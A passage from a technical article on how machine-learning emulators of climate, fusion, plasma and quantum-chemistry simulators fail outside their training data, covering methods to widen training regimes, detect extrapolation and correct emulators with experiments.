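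ACE2-SOM, mentioned earlier, was trained only on fully adjusted climates. At tripled carbon dioxide, which was not in its training data, its error was 74% lower for average surface temperature and 70% lower for rainfall than that of a coarser version of the physics-based model. When carbon dioxide rose gradually, by 2% a year, the model also tracked conditions near the surface well, but its stratospheric temperatures jumped at certain carbon dioxide levels.

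After an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the emulator's lower atmosphere made an unphysical jump to a fully adjusted climate in about 90 days. Clark and colleagues infer that the network had mainly learned which climate accompanies each carbon dioxide level, and much less about how the atmosphere changes over six hours. The slab ocean still warmed at a plausible rate, but partly for the wrong reasons.

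The 2026 model also trained on a new kind of simulation. In nine five-year runs of SHiELD, the ocean warmed steadily by 1 K a year, while the modellers reset carbon dioxide every 30 days to a random level between a quarter of the 1997 concentration and 16 times it. The full training set had 90 years of data, compared with 120 for ACE2-SOM. A third came from historical conditions, a third from adjusted climates and a third from the new runs.

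The new model then passed both tests. With the ocean 4 K warmer than observed, its pattern of surface warming differed from SHiELD's by 0.22 K (root mean square). After an abrupt quadrupling of CO2, its temperatures, rainfall and radiation closely followed SHiELD's over the first 90 days, and its temperatures and outgoing radiation continued to do so for ten years.

Clark and colleagues also trained the same network on 90 years of data without the random runs. It did better than the older emulators, but it still warmed too fast after carbon dioxide was quadrupled and had not reached the right climate after ten years. Adding a constraint that forces this model to conserve energy globally slowed the false warming but did not eliminate it. The model trained with the random runs approximately conserved energy even without the constraint. A conservation law limits the total energy in the atmosphere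 but doesn't determine how much of the warming comes from the ocean and how much from carbon dioxide.

The new runs include oceans up to 5 K warmer than today's at many carbon dioxide levels, so both tests now fall largely within the training regime. The model's success on them shows how to widen that regime efficiently, but it is weak evidence about extrapolation beyond it. The model still has no inputs for methane, aerosols (small airborne particles, many of which cool the climate) or other forcings, and its sea ice follows a fixed yearly cycle in the slab-ocean runs. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the stratosphere abruptly changed state in year 506, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years. The new training data also had to come from a simulator rather than ERA5, because nobody can vary carbon dioxide at random in the real atmosphere.

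### Inputs that barely change with warming

Another remedy is to describe the atmosphere with variables whose range stays nearly the same in a warmer climate. Tom Beucler and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as climate-invariant machine learning. Their simplest example is relative humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold. At 26 °C, air can hold vapour up to a pressure of about 33.6 hPa. At 30 °C and 80% relative humidity, the vapour pressure is 33.9 hPa, so a network trained only on air at 26 °C would have no examples of so much vapour, but it could have many with a relative humidity of 80%. The filter-scale Reynolds number served the same purpose in turbulence closures.

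Liu and O'Gorman, in *CERA*, tested this idea on a closure for clouds and rain in a simulated world covered by ocean. They trained networks on the present climate and tested them with the sea surface 4 K warmer. A network that received ordinary temperature and water content had an average R² of 0.72 in the present climate and 0.26 in the warm one. Replacing these inputs with relative humidity and a measure of buoyancy, following Beucler's method, raised R² in the warm climate to 0.46 and left it at 0.72 in the present one.

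CERA learns suitable variables instead of relying on an expert to choose them. One network compresses inputs from the present and warm climates into a few features, and is penalized when the features' distributions differ between the two climates. A second network learns to predict clouds and rain from these features, using correct answers from the present climate only. CERA's R² was 0.75 in the present climate and 0.53 in the warm one.

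CERA needs inputs from the warmer climate, though not the resulting clouds and rain. Matching the two distributions doesn't ensure that a feature has the same effect in both climates. CERA lost accuracy near the surface in the tropics. When Liu and O'Gorman added heating by radiation to the task, CERA did about as well in the warm climate as the expert-chosen inputs. They tested the closures only on separate predictions, not inside a climate model.

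Han and colleagues ran an emulator inside a climate model, and it worked at 4 K of warming with ordinary inputs. They trained a network on output from a detailed cloud model under present conditions, then used it to replace the cloud and convection formulas in CAM5, a conventional climate model. The simulation remained stable for ten years with a 4 K warmer ocean. Its error in average rainfall relative to the detailed model was 0.92 mm a day, about the same as the 0.89 mm a day of the unmodified CAM5. Over land and sea ice, the simulation was 0.54 K too warm on average, while the unmodified CAM5 was 0.92 K too cold. The simulation also produced far too much liquid cloud water in some regions.

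The network also received the state of the air and clouds at the two previous time steps. The simulation became unstable without this history, which fits the coarse-graining theory described earlier, in which hidden variables give a coarse model a memory of the past. Han and colleagues compared averages over several years, in which many errors cancel, while Liu and O'Gorman scored each prediction separately, so their results conflict less than they seem to. But a network that works at one level of warming may fail at a higher one. Han and colleagues note that an earlier network, tested in an ocean-covered world, worked with 2 K of warming but made large errors with 4 K.

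### A known pathway for carbon dioxide

Relative humidity can replace water content, but no such substitution separates carbon dioxide from ocean temperature. Physicists do know how carbon dioxide first affects the atmosphere, because it changes how air absorbs and emits radiation. In *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge in a method called ReRoute. It changes a trained emulator G to

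next state = G(current state, s₀, other inputs) + Γ(s₀, s)

where s is the actual carbon dioxide level and s₀ a fixed reference level. The term Γ comes from a physical calculation of how the difference between the two levels changes the atmosphere. The network always receives s₀, so it can no longer use carbon dioxide as a stand-in for ocean warming. A short round of fine-tuning on the original data lets it adjust.

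In the toy case, the modeller would supply the known direct effect of carbon dioxide on land, which is zero, by fixing b at 0. With b fixed, the same data determine that a is 1.5, although they could not separate a from b before. Yao and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, which holds only if the supplied pathway is right and the data vary enough to show how the rest of the system responds.

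They applied ReRoute to the network that Clark and colleagues had trained without random carbon dioxide runs. The error score below combines all of the emulator's outputs:

| Test | Change in error with ReRoute |
|---|---|
| Historical conditions, 2012–2020 | 0.036 to 0.033 |
| Historical sea temperatures, fixed carbon dioxide | 0.031 to 0.033 |
| Abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide | 18.2% lower |
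| Random carbon dioxide levels | 0.114 to 0.078 (31.8% lower) |

ReRoute helped when the inputs separated widely and made little difference otherwise. Even with ReRoute, the error was more than twice as high with random carbon dioxide as under historical conditions. If a simulator is available, adding the random runs looks more effective than ReRoute, although Yao and colleagues did not score both on the same scale.

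ReRoute's main advantage is that it also works on emulators trained on ERA5. With carbon dioxide held at its 1940 level and all other inputs following history, the ordinary ACE2 lost much of its surface warming. The version modified with ReRoute kept most of it, as it should, because the ocean still warmed. The modified version also produced 43.6 tropical cyclones a year, closer to ERA5's 40.3 than the ordinary version's 49.8. Nobody knows exactly what the real atmosphere would have done with less carbon dioxide, so the temperature result is only a check of plausibility.

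### Choosing simulations for their variety

Emulators that predict global temperature from emissions have a related problem. Modelling centres mostly simulate plausible future pathways, in which greenhouse gases and aerosols change together, so an emulator trained on these pathways may learn little about the separate effect of each.

Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, used an algorithm to design the training scenario. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary emissions history, simulates the resulting temperatures with a simple climate model, trains an emulator on them and measures the emulator's error on a set of target scenarios. Because the climate model is differentiable, the algorithm can then calculate how a small change in each year's emissions would affect that error. It adjusts the emissions to reduce the error and repeats the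 cycle, in one example 1,000 times. The resulting pathway can include emissions that no government would plan for, such as large negative ones.

An emulator trained on one such scenario beat an emulator trained on six standard ones. When Womack and colleagues changed only one gas or aerosol at a time, it had the lower error for all five they tested. The standard emulator had the advantage of being tested on its own training scenarios, but the algorithm had also optimized for many of the scenarios in these comparisons.

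A better check was to run the designed scenarios in a second, more complex climate model that the algorithm had never used. An emulator trained on the resulting output again outperformed one trained on the standard scenarios. These emulators predict only temperature, as a global average or for bands of latitude, so the method is untested for an emulator of the full atmosphere such as ACE2. In the random carbon dioxide runs, which followed the same principle, the modellers chose the variation themselves.

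### Tests without simulated futures

Many emulators train on simulations of a warmer future under several emissions scenarios, so testing them on one more scenario measures little extrapolation. A 2026 benchmark avoided this problem by training three networks only on the years 1850 to 2014, then testing them on 2015 to 2023 and under different emissions scenarios. The large pretrained model ClimaX had the lowest error, but its accuracy varied more than that of the smaller networks when conditions changed. Its rainfall error rose by up to 8.4% under extreme emissions, which is a mild failure compared with predicting that land cools when the ocean warms. The benchmark's conclusion is that even large models need training across scenarios.

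In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) test emulators across seasons instead of using simulations of the future. To check whether this seasonal test predicts performance under climate change, they first trained 200 small networks of different designs to predict monthly rainfall from ERA5 data. They trained the networks on the cooler season and tested them on the warmer one, then repeated the experiment with 1979 to 1988 for training and 2019 to 2025 for testing. In three of four regions, the designs that did better across seasons also did better across the decades.

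Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then tested seven designs of cloud and radiation emulator, five of them top entries in a public competition. They trained 336 networks, each on one season in one region, and tested them on the other three seasons. Because some seasons are harder to predict than others, they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season. For every design, this ratio generally rose as the training and test seasons became more different. They conclude that current emulators of this type are not robust to a changing climate.

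The seasonal test needs no new simulations, but it cannot detect the failure that affected ACE2. Carbon dioxide hardly changes between winter and summer, so an emulator could confuse its effect with the ocean's and still pass.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also used the test to compare ways of predicting radiation at the surface. A physical formula with only 38 adjustable numbers lost the least accuracy in unfamiliar seasons, but was the least accurate in the season it had been fitted to. They then built a model from several small networks, with separate ones for clear and cloudy skies, and gave each only the variables relevant to its task. This model lost less accuracy in unfamiliar seasons than the other networks, and was considerably more accurate than the formula in the training season. Like ReRoute, this approach uses only part of the known physics and depends on an expert to choose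 that part correctly.

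## Can an emulator detect that it has left its training regime?

The tests described so far relied on correct answers for the new conditions, from a simulator or from observations. An emulator's user rarely has these, so a detector uses only the new input and the emulator to estimate how far to trust a prediction. Most detectors use disagreement among several emulators, distance from the training data, or error bars.

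### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble here is a set of emulators trained separately for the same task, unlike the weather ensembles described earlier. The modeller trains, say, five networks from different random starting weights, runs all five on the new input and computes the standard deviation of their predictions. Where the training data determine the function, the networks make similar predictions. Elsewhere their predictions can differ, so a large spread indicates that the data don't determine the answer.

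A small spread is weaker evidence, because networks of the same design share an inductive bias. In the earlier example of ReLU networks trained on x² between 0 and 2, suppose five networks continue past x = 2 with slopes between 3.9 and 4.1. At x = 10 their predictions all lie between 35.2 and 36.8, but the true value is 100.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues observed this problem in neural network potentials for carbon (*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, 2025). They built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways, for example by resampling the training data or changing the starting weights, and compressed and stretched graphene, graphite and diamond beyond the training regime. The spread of the ensembles' predictions at first grew more slowly than the error, then levelled off or shrank while the error kept growing.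 For diamond, most DFT energies fell outside the ensemble's one-standard-deviation band. The networks' tanh units saturate, or flatten out, far from the data, which could make the predictions converge. This can't be the whole explanation, because the units were also saturated near the crystal's normal spacing, where the predictions were good.

An ensemble can still be useful for ranking cases by risk of error. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested ensembles of five networks on seven engineering datasets, under conditions that were rare or absent in training. Wider error bars tended to accompany larger errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation). But the bars were too narrow, containing the true value 60% of the time instead of the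 intended 95%.

### Distance from the training data

The simplest distance check is whether an input lies within the training range. In *Conformally Calibrated Adaptive Computation in Neural Operators*, Ibrahim, Burger and Jonathan (2026) tested an emulator of flow through porous material on much more varied materials than those in training. The average jump in permeability between neighbouring grid points was at most 0.78 in the familiar cases and at least 4.8 in the new ones, so a range check on this quantity flagged every new case without running the emulator.

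A range check misses familiar values in a new combination. The Mahalanobis distance d can catch these:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is a list of features of the new case, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Take two features with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The point (1, 1) has a distance of 1.0, while the point (1, −1) has a distance of 6.3, although 1 and −1 are equally common values for each feature. A warm sea combined with low carbon dioxide would stand out in the same way against the training data of the early ACE models.

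Modellers often measure an input's distance from the training data in the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, because these emphasize what matters for the prediction. But a network may discard a difference that matters. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, constructed pairs of very different atomic surroundings, each with 50 neighbours, whose representations in a potential's last hidden layer were almost identical. That layer depends on only 17 numbers, while the positions of 50 neighbours take 150 coordinates to describe. A distance score computed there would rate an unfamiliar arrangement as familiar if the other arrangement in its pair were in the training data.

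### An extrapolation grade for every atom

Lysogorskiy and colleagues therefore built their extrapolation grade for GRACE, a family of universal potentials, from an earlier stage of the network. In the two-layer version, 7,194 numbers describe each atom's surroundings. The procedure rescales these numbers to a standard magnitude, compresses them to 128 by a fixed random mixing, and appends three numbers that record the original magnitudes.

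For each chemical element, the procedure then sorts the training atoms into clusters with similar descriptions. A new atom's grade is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster of its element, divided by a threshold for that cluster. The threshold is the median training distance plus three standard deviations, estimated in a way that limits the influence of outliers. An atom with a grade above 1 counts as an extrapolation, though 2% to 5% of the training atoms also have grades above 1.

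A version without the rescaling ranked errors slightly better, but it failed to flag stretched crystals of all six elements tested. This happened because the numbers shrink towards zero as neighbours move beyond the potential's cutoff, and zero lay inside the very broad spread of the training data.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues tested how well the grade ranks real errors. They trained a potential on 30,000 OMat24 structures, then compared the grades with force errors on other OMat24 structures and on SMAX, a dataset that extends beyond OMat24's coverage. The table gives the rank correlations.

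| Score | OMat24 | SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of the atom alone | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Grade averaged over the atom and its neighbours | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three potentials | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The ensemble ranked errors better, but it requires training and running three potentials. Calculating the grade increases a simulation's computing time by between less than 1% and about 6%, so users can check every atom at every step.

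A low grade does not guarantee a small error. With eight clusters per element, 27% of the SMAX atoms with a grade of at most 1 had force errors above 0.5 eV/Å, compared with 48% of all SMAX atoms. On OMat24 the shares were 12% and 15%, so filtering by grade helped little there. The grade is more useful for finding very large errors. For a potential trained on the full OMat24 dataset, the average error in a force component on SMAX was 0.12 eV/Å for unflagged atoms and 8.4 eV/Å for flagged ones, although a few extreme structures account for much of the second figure.

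### Error bars and conformal prediction

A network can also learn to output an error bar with each prediction. Training adjusts the bar to match the scatter of the data, so nothing constrains it where there are no data. One model tested by Lawal and colleagues predicted buildings' heating needs using decision trees, which give a constant answer beyond the training range. The training buildings had glazing ratios of up to 25%, and the test buildings had ratios of 40%. Its 95% error bars contained the true value for only 2% of the test buildings.

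Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose error bars grow with distance from the data, avoid this failure, but their bars can be too wide to be useful. In a test on ship turbines, one Gaussian process's error bars covered every true value but were twice as wide as the quantity's entire range. How fast the bars widen depends on an assumption about the function's smoothness, and the training data can't be used to check that assumption outside their own range.

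Conformal prediction replaces such assumptions with measured errors. Suppose an emulator predicts temperature, and the modeller has 100 held-out cases with correct answers:

1. Compute the size of the error on each of the 100 cases.
2. Sort the errors and take the 91st smallest, say 0.8 °C.
3. Report every new prediction as the emulator's value ± 0.8 °C.

If a new case comes from the same conditions as the 100 cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 91st smallest of the 100 errors is therefore at least 91/101, or about 90.1%. This holds for any emulator and any distribution of errors.

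The guarantee that conformal prediction gives for its error bars holds on average over all cases, not for each kind of case. It can also apply to each point of a predicted field separately. With a 90% target, the true value may then still fall outside the error bar at about a tenth of the points in a map. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports that bars of this type contained 89.1% of true values, against a target of 90%.

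Under new conditions, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. If errors follow a bell curve and become twice as large, an error bar that covered 90% of cases covers only 59%. *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (Millard, Lindemann and Baheri, 2025) uses a general bound in which coverage is at least 90% minus the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. This distance is 0 for identical conditions and 1 for conditions that don't overlap, so the bound guarantees nothing for true extrapolation, much like the bound on classification error discussed earlier.

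Lawal and colleagues tested conformal methods with a target coverage of 95%. Under familiar conditions, the methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under the most unfamiliar conditions, the three standard methods covered 48%, 56% and 75% on average. A weighted version gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and returns no finite error bar if there are too few of them. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, it returned no finite error bar for 98% of cases. In a test on the strength of old concrete, it returned finite error bars for 3% of cases, but only 67% of those contained the true value.

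Calibration can also fail without new conditions if the held-out cases are too similar to the training data. Lawal and colleagues calibrated models of jet engine wear on random measurements instead of whole engines, so the same engines appeared in both the training and calibration data. Coverage on unseen engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points.

### Alarms on unseen tokamaks

A tokamak confines hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field, and instabilities at the plasma's edge limit the pressure it can hold. Simulators take minutes to hours to compute how fast such an instability grows. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) combined fast emulators of this growth rate with conformal error bars, an ensemble alarm and a distance alarm.

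The main dataset contains 38,879 simulated plasmas resembling those of the JET tokamak. Vakhshouri trained an emulator on the less triangular plasma cross-sections and tested it on the more triangular ones. Coverage, the share of cases that fell within the emulator's error bars, dropped from 90.1% to 85.3%. This was below the 90% target, but Vakhshouri had predicted a larger drop. The ensemble alarm flagged only 2% of the new cases, but 92% of those were outside their error bars. The distance alarm flagged 22%. Sending the 22.7% of cases flagged by either alarm to the simulator raised coverage on the rest to 92.5%.

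In a harder test, Vakhshouri applied an emulator trained on the JET-like data to plasmas from five real tokamaks, and the alarms rejected all five. For the DIII-D tokamak, every summary quantity, such as size and current, lay within its training range, but the ensemble's spread was 0.053, above the threshold of 0.030. The plasma's pressure was more sharply concentrated at the centre than in the training data, which a check of the summary quantities alone would have missed.

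The rejections were justified for SPARC, one of the five machines. An emulator trained on the JET-like data tended to rate the more unstable SPARC plasmas as more stable, and the rank correlation between its growth rates and the simulated ones was −0.52. Part of this disagreement may come from the simulators, because the code used to train the emulator ignores the plasma's electrical resistance, while the code used for the SPARC reference values includes it. A new emulator trained on simulations of SPARC and DIII-D plasmas did much better on held-out SPARC plasmas. Its average error was 0.087, compared with 0.200 for always guessing the median.

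In a separate test on six real plasmas, an ensemble alarm flagged the three from tokamaks absent from training (JET, NSTX and ITER) and none of the three used in training. Six cases are too few to estimate how often the alarm works. For JET, the emulator predicted a growth rate of 0.11, while the simulator gave 1.81. Vakhshouri also found that the code prepared inputs differently for most of the training data than for real machines, which may have contributed to this error. The distance alarm did not distinguish between the two groups. It flagged all six plasmas because nearly all the training data had one shape.

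### Flag, simulate and retrain

A flagged case can become training data. The user runs the reference simulator on it, adds the result to the training set, retrains the emulator and updates the detector. Because these cases lie where the emulator is least reliable, they should improve it more than randomly chosen cases would.

It takes few simulations to make an error bar reliable again. For the more triangular plasmas, Vakhshouri recalibrated the bar on 30 new simulator runs, which widened it from ±0.016 to ±0.026 and returned average coverage to 90.3%. Coverage was still 82% or lower for the worst 5% of selections of 30 runs. The runs have to be a random sample, because cases chosen for being difficult do not represent the rest.

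In one test, retraining an emulator on all 6,999 available cases reduced its error on new shapes from 0.0138 to 0.0122. Closing half of this gap took 107 new simulations chosen using the ensemble's disagreement, compared with 119 chosen at random. This 10% saving in simulations fell short of the 30% that Vakhshouri had set as the criterion for success. Guidance seemed to help more with larger budgets, since 1,000 guided runs matched the error obtained with all 6,999. The shift was mild, so these numbers may not apply to a very different machine.

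Lysogorskiy and colleagues tested guided selection on aluminium, with a large GRACE potential standing in for DFT. They trained a small potential on 50 structures of the solid at 300 and 500 K, then added 200 structures, either from ordinary simulations or from simulations pushed towards higher extrapolation grades. On liquid aluminium, the force error was 37.9 meV/Å with the ordinary structures and 18.4 meV/Å with the guided ones, but below about 700 K the ordinary structures gave slightly better results. With silicon, the guided structures cut the error on the liquid from 687 to 258 meV/Å but made the potential worse near room temperature than it was with only the first 50 structures. The potentials fine-tuned on compressed crystals likewise improved under new conditions and got worse under familiar ones.

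If the emulator is one part of a running simulation, the simulation can fall back on another method when a detector flags an input as unlike the training data. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (2022) describes a climate model with a learned correction to its temperature, humidity and winds. The corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one until a detector switched the correction off in unusual columns of air. The simulation then remained stable and had less bias than the uncorrected model, although the detector flagged a large fraction of the columns.

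### Familiar inputs with a different mechanism

All these detectors compute their scores from the input alone, so they cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce different outcomes from the same input.

Ibrahim and colleagues' emulator of a simple one-dimensional flow receives the starting state but not the viscosity, which was 0.01 throughout training. When they tested it on similar starting states with a viscosity of 0.001, the average error rose about 254-fold, and the share of predictions within the allowed error fell from 100% to 0%. Their check compared the full network with simplified versions of itself, and these agreed about as well as before because they shared the same error.

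The same thing can happen outside simulations. Lawal and colleagues trained models on data from before December to estimate carbon monoxide levels from a cheap air-quality sensor's signals, then used them through the winter. At most 1.6% of the new readings lay outside the training range of any input. But cold weather and ageing changed how the sensor responded to the gas, and a Gaussian process's 95% error bars contained only 69% to 74% of the true values in each month from December to March. The weighted conformal method gave no answer for 68% of the readings, so the combinations of inputs had changed somewhat, but changes in the inputs can't show how the sensor's response to the gas has changed.

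Retraining only on flagged cases does not solve this problem, because the misleading cases are never flagged. Users also need to check some unflagged predictions at random. In 30 checks, accurate 90% error bars should miss about 3 true values, while error bars that cover only 60% would miss about 12. The correct values need to come from a source that includes the new mechanism. For the flow emulator, a simulator run at the right viscosity is enough, but the ageing sensor requires measurements from a reference instrument.

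## Can an emulator be more accurate than the simulator it learned from?

An emulator trained on simulator output reproduces the simulator's errors along with its physics, even on inputs similar to its training data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Deep learning-based surrogate models outperform simulators and could hasten scientific discoveries* describes an emulator of fusion experiments that runs in a fraction of a second, compared with half an hour for the simulator. Despite its title, the article reports that the emulator outperformed other emulators, while its errors were nearly indistinguishable from the simulator's.

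An emulator can sometimes be more accurate than the coarse solver it learned from because its structure happens to suit the true equation better, as Koehler and Thuerey proved for some simple cases. Otherwise, it needs information that the simulator lacks, such as measurements or results from a more accurate calculation.

### Simulator, discrepancy and noise

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, introduced the standard way to combine a simulator with measurements. It splits each measurement y into three parts:

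y(x) = S(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x describes the experiment, S is the simulator and θ stands for settings whose true values are uncertain. The discrepancy δ is the simulator error that remains with the best settings, and ε is random measurement noise. The modeller estimates θ and δ from experiments, often using an emulator in place of a slow simulator.

The discrepancy is itself a learned function, and its training regime consists only of the experiments. Suppose a simulator predicts an output of x², and an experiment at x = 10 gives 81 instead of 100. At least three corrections fit this result:

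| Correction | Prediction at x = 10 | At x = 10.5 | At x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is always 19 lower | 81 | 91.3 | 381 |
| The output is always 19% lower | 81 | 89.3 | 324 |
| The real input is always 1 lower than intended | 81 | 90.3 | 361 |

A second experiment at x = 10.5 would hardly help, because the predictions there differ by only 2, which may be less than the measurement noise. At x = 20 they differ by 57. A δ that fades to zero away from the experiments is another common choice, and it would return the uncorrected value of 400.

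The third correction changes θ, while the others change δ. Since nearby data can't distinguish these corrections, the method can produce unreasonable values of θ, as Tuo and Wu showed in 2016. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) notes that the method's predictions of the physical response are more robust than its estimates of θ. This is because, as the table shows, the choice of correction barely affects predictions near the experiments, though it affects them greatly far away.

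### Correcting fusion simulations with a few laser shots

In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a small capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. Simulations have to simplify the physics, and experiments are scarce. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires about ten full-scale shots with this fuel a year, according to *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023).

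Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2018), in *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments*, learned the correction by fine-tuning, without writing a formula for δ. They trained networks on 30,000 runs of a fast one-dimensional simulator, which covered nine features of the laser pulse and the capsule. Then they kept the first three layers fixed and retrained the last two on only 23 shots from the Omega laser. For most shots, the simulated fusion yield needed correcting by more than a factor of ten.

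To test prediction, Humbird and her co-authors trained the networks on the 19 oldest shots and accurately predicted the four newest, which lay outside the range of the earlier shots but inside the range of the simulations. They warn that the networks may be inaccurate far from the experimental data, and recommend small steps. They also tried first calibrating the networks to a more detailed simulator, which took ten hours per run instead of ten minutes. This brought no significant benefit, because the detailed simulator was no closer to the measurements.

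NIF shots vary in too many design features for this approach. Simulations could fill a region of ten design parameters, but such a region rarely contains more than a dozen shots. Shots with different designs often perform similarly, though, so Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, corrected the simulator's outputs instead. They trained a network on 160,000 simulations to compress seven measurable results, such as yield and fuel temperature, into five numbers and then reconstruct the results from those numbers. They then retrained its last two layers to predict the measured results of real shots from the simulated ones.

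In a test on the seven most recent of 47 shots, the network's corrections reduced the simulations' average error from 110% to under 7%. The error fell from 200% to 7% for one of the two fuel temperatures, and from 50% to 14% for the duration of the fusion burn. The yield errors, which fell to 3% and 7%, are errors in the logarithm of the yield, so the error in the energy itself was larger. Improvement levelled off after 15 to 20 shots, partly because the network was small and partly because the shots performed alike. The correction can work on a new design whose performance resembles that of earlier shots, but none of the 47 shots had ignited, so the network had no examples of ignition to learn from.

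### Forecasting the ignition shot

Ignition here means that a shot releases more fusion energy than the laser delivers. In August 2021, a NIF shot came close, with 1.35 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from a 1.9 MJ laser pulse. Attempts to repeat it showed that the design was extremely sensitive to small flaws. Kustowski's team used the variation between these shots to forecast how a new design would perform:

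1. They trained an emulator on about 30,000 simulations that varied eight inputs, including the asymmetry of the compression and the amount of capsule material that mixes into the fuel.
2. For the August shot and its repeats, they searched for the inputs that best reproduced the measurements. Such a search takes about a million evaluations, too many for the simulator itself.
3. They combined the results into one probability distribution of the flaws to expect in a shot.
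4. They ran dozens of simulations of the new design and fine-tuned the emulator on them.
5. They fed the distribution of flaws through the new emulator to get a distribution of yields.

This correction is of the third kind in the table because it changes the simulator's inputs and lets the physics determine the effect on the output. A fixed correction to the yield could not account for how the same asymmetry can ruin one design and barely affect another. The method still assumes that the new shots will have flaws like those in the old ones.

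The new design used 2.05 MJ of laser energy, 8% more than before, with a thicker capsule and a more symmetric implosion. Published figures for its predicted chance of ignition vary. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports more than 70%. Kustowski and colleagues give 48%, against 7% for the August 2021 design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2% and 17.3% for the same two designs, and reports that the team showed its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations* (Kruse, Kur and colleagues) also puts the chance at about 50%, which is the best-documented figure for what the team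 predicted in advance.

On 5 December 2022 the shot released 3.15 MJ and became the first to ignite. One success is weak evidence for a 50% forecast, since it is only twice as likely under that forecast as under a 25% forecast. The size of the yield is more informative because the team had projected two to three times the August 2021 yield and the shot produced 2.3 times as much, towards the upper end of the model's most likely range.

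The shot's design differed only modestly from the earlier one, but its outcome was far outside the range of earlier results. The new simulations covered the new design, so the emulator didn't have to extrapolate from the old one. Only the distribution of flaws had to carry over. The result supports using such corrections for the next step in a series of experiments, but it is little evidence of how they would perform on a very different kind of target.

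### Later fusion shots

Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the 2.05 MJ design also matched the predictions. These shots tested whether the model had captured the variation within one design, which is easier than predicting a new one. A harder test is a larger jump in laser energy. In the 2024 conference abstract *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments*, Humbird, Gaffney and colleagues announced their first predictions for extrapolating from 1.9 to 2.2 MJ, but it does not include the outcome.

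Progress at NIF may make an old correction obsolete. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025), the facility had achieved ignition eight times by late May 2025. The record shot used 2.08 MJ of laser energy, barely more than the first ignition shot, but released 8.6 MJ, 2.7 times as much as the first. Better capsules contributed much of the improvement, so a distribution of flaws inferred from the 2021 capsules would probably be too pessimistic for the newer ones.

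Predictions for individual shots also remain uncertain. *Pre-shot predictions and post-shot analysis of high yield implosions* calls them challenging because the fusion reactions heat the fuel and amplify the effects of small defects. For one design not yet fired, Kustowski's team predicted an 83% chance of ignition, with the middle half of possible yields running from 2.8 to 7.3 MJ. Forecasts this broad can help researchers choose between designs, even though they don't precisely predict the result of a single shot.

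Experimental data also remain scarce. *Decomposition-Guided Diffusion Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion Prediction* (2026) introduced a benchmark that pairs 50,000 simulations with only 232 real shots.

### Correcting quantum chemistry with a better calculation

An interatomic potential learned from DFT inherits DFT's errors in the same way, but chemists can correct many of them without an experiment. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for the exchange-correlation functional, the part of the energy that covers the subtler effects of electrons on one another. Every practical DFT calculation approximates this functional.

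In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Skala, a neural network that supplies this functional. They trained it on energies from wavefunction methods, which treat the interactions between electrons more directly than ordinary DFT and are far more accurate. Skala predicts the energy needed to break a small molecule into atoms to within about 1 kcal/mol, which is accurate enough for calculations to be useful substitutes for many laboratory measurements. It needs about as much computation as the simpler conventional functionals. A potential trained on DFT with Skala could therefore be more accurate than one trained on DFT with those functionals.

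Skala needed accurate data on more kinds of chemistry to become more widely accurate. After the researchers added a modest amount, it matched the best hybrid functionals, which are slower, on molecules made of main-group elements such as carbon, oxygen and chlorine. But accurate data are hard to produce for large molecules. The computation for the standard reference method, CCSD(T), grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the computation by 128.

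DeepMind's DM21, an earlier learned functional, shows what can happen without such data. Its developers trained it on main-group chemistry, where it is clearly more accurate than B3LYP, a functional chemists have used for decades. In 2024, Zhao, Gould and Vuckovic applied it to molecules containing transition metals such as iron. The calculations often failed to converge on an answer. When they did converge, DM21 was about as accurate as B3LYP and occasionally better. It had lost most of its advantage on these molecules, even though the exact functional is the same for all elements.

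### Learning from the observed atmosphere

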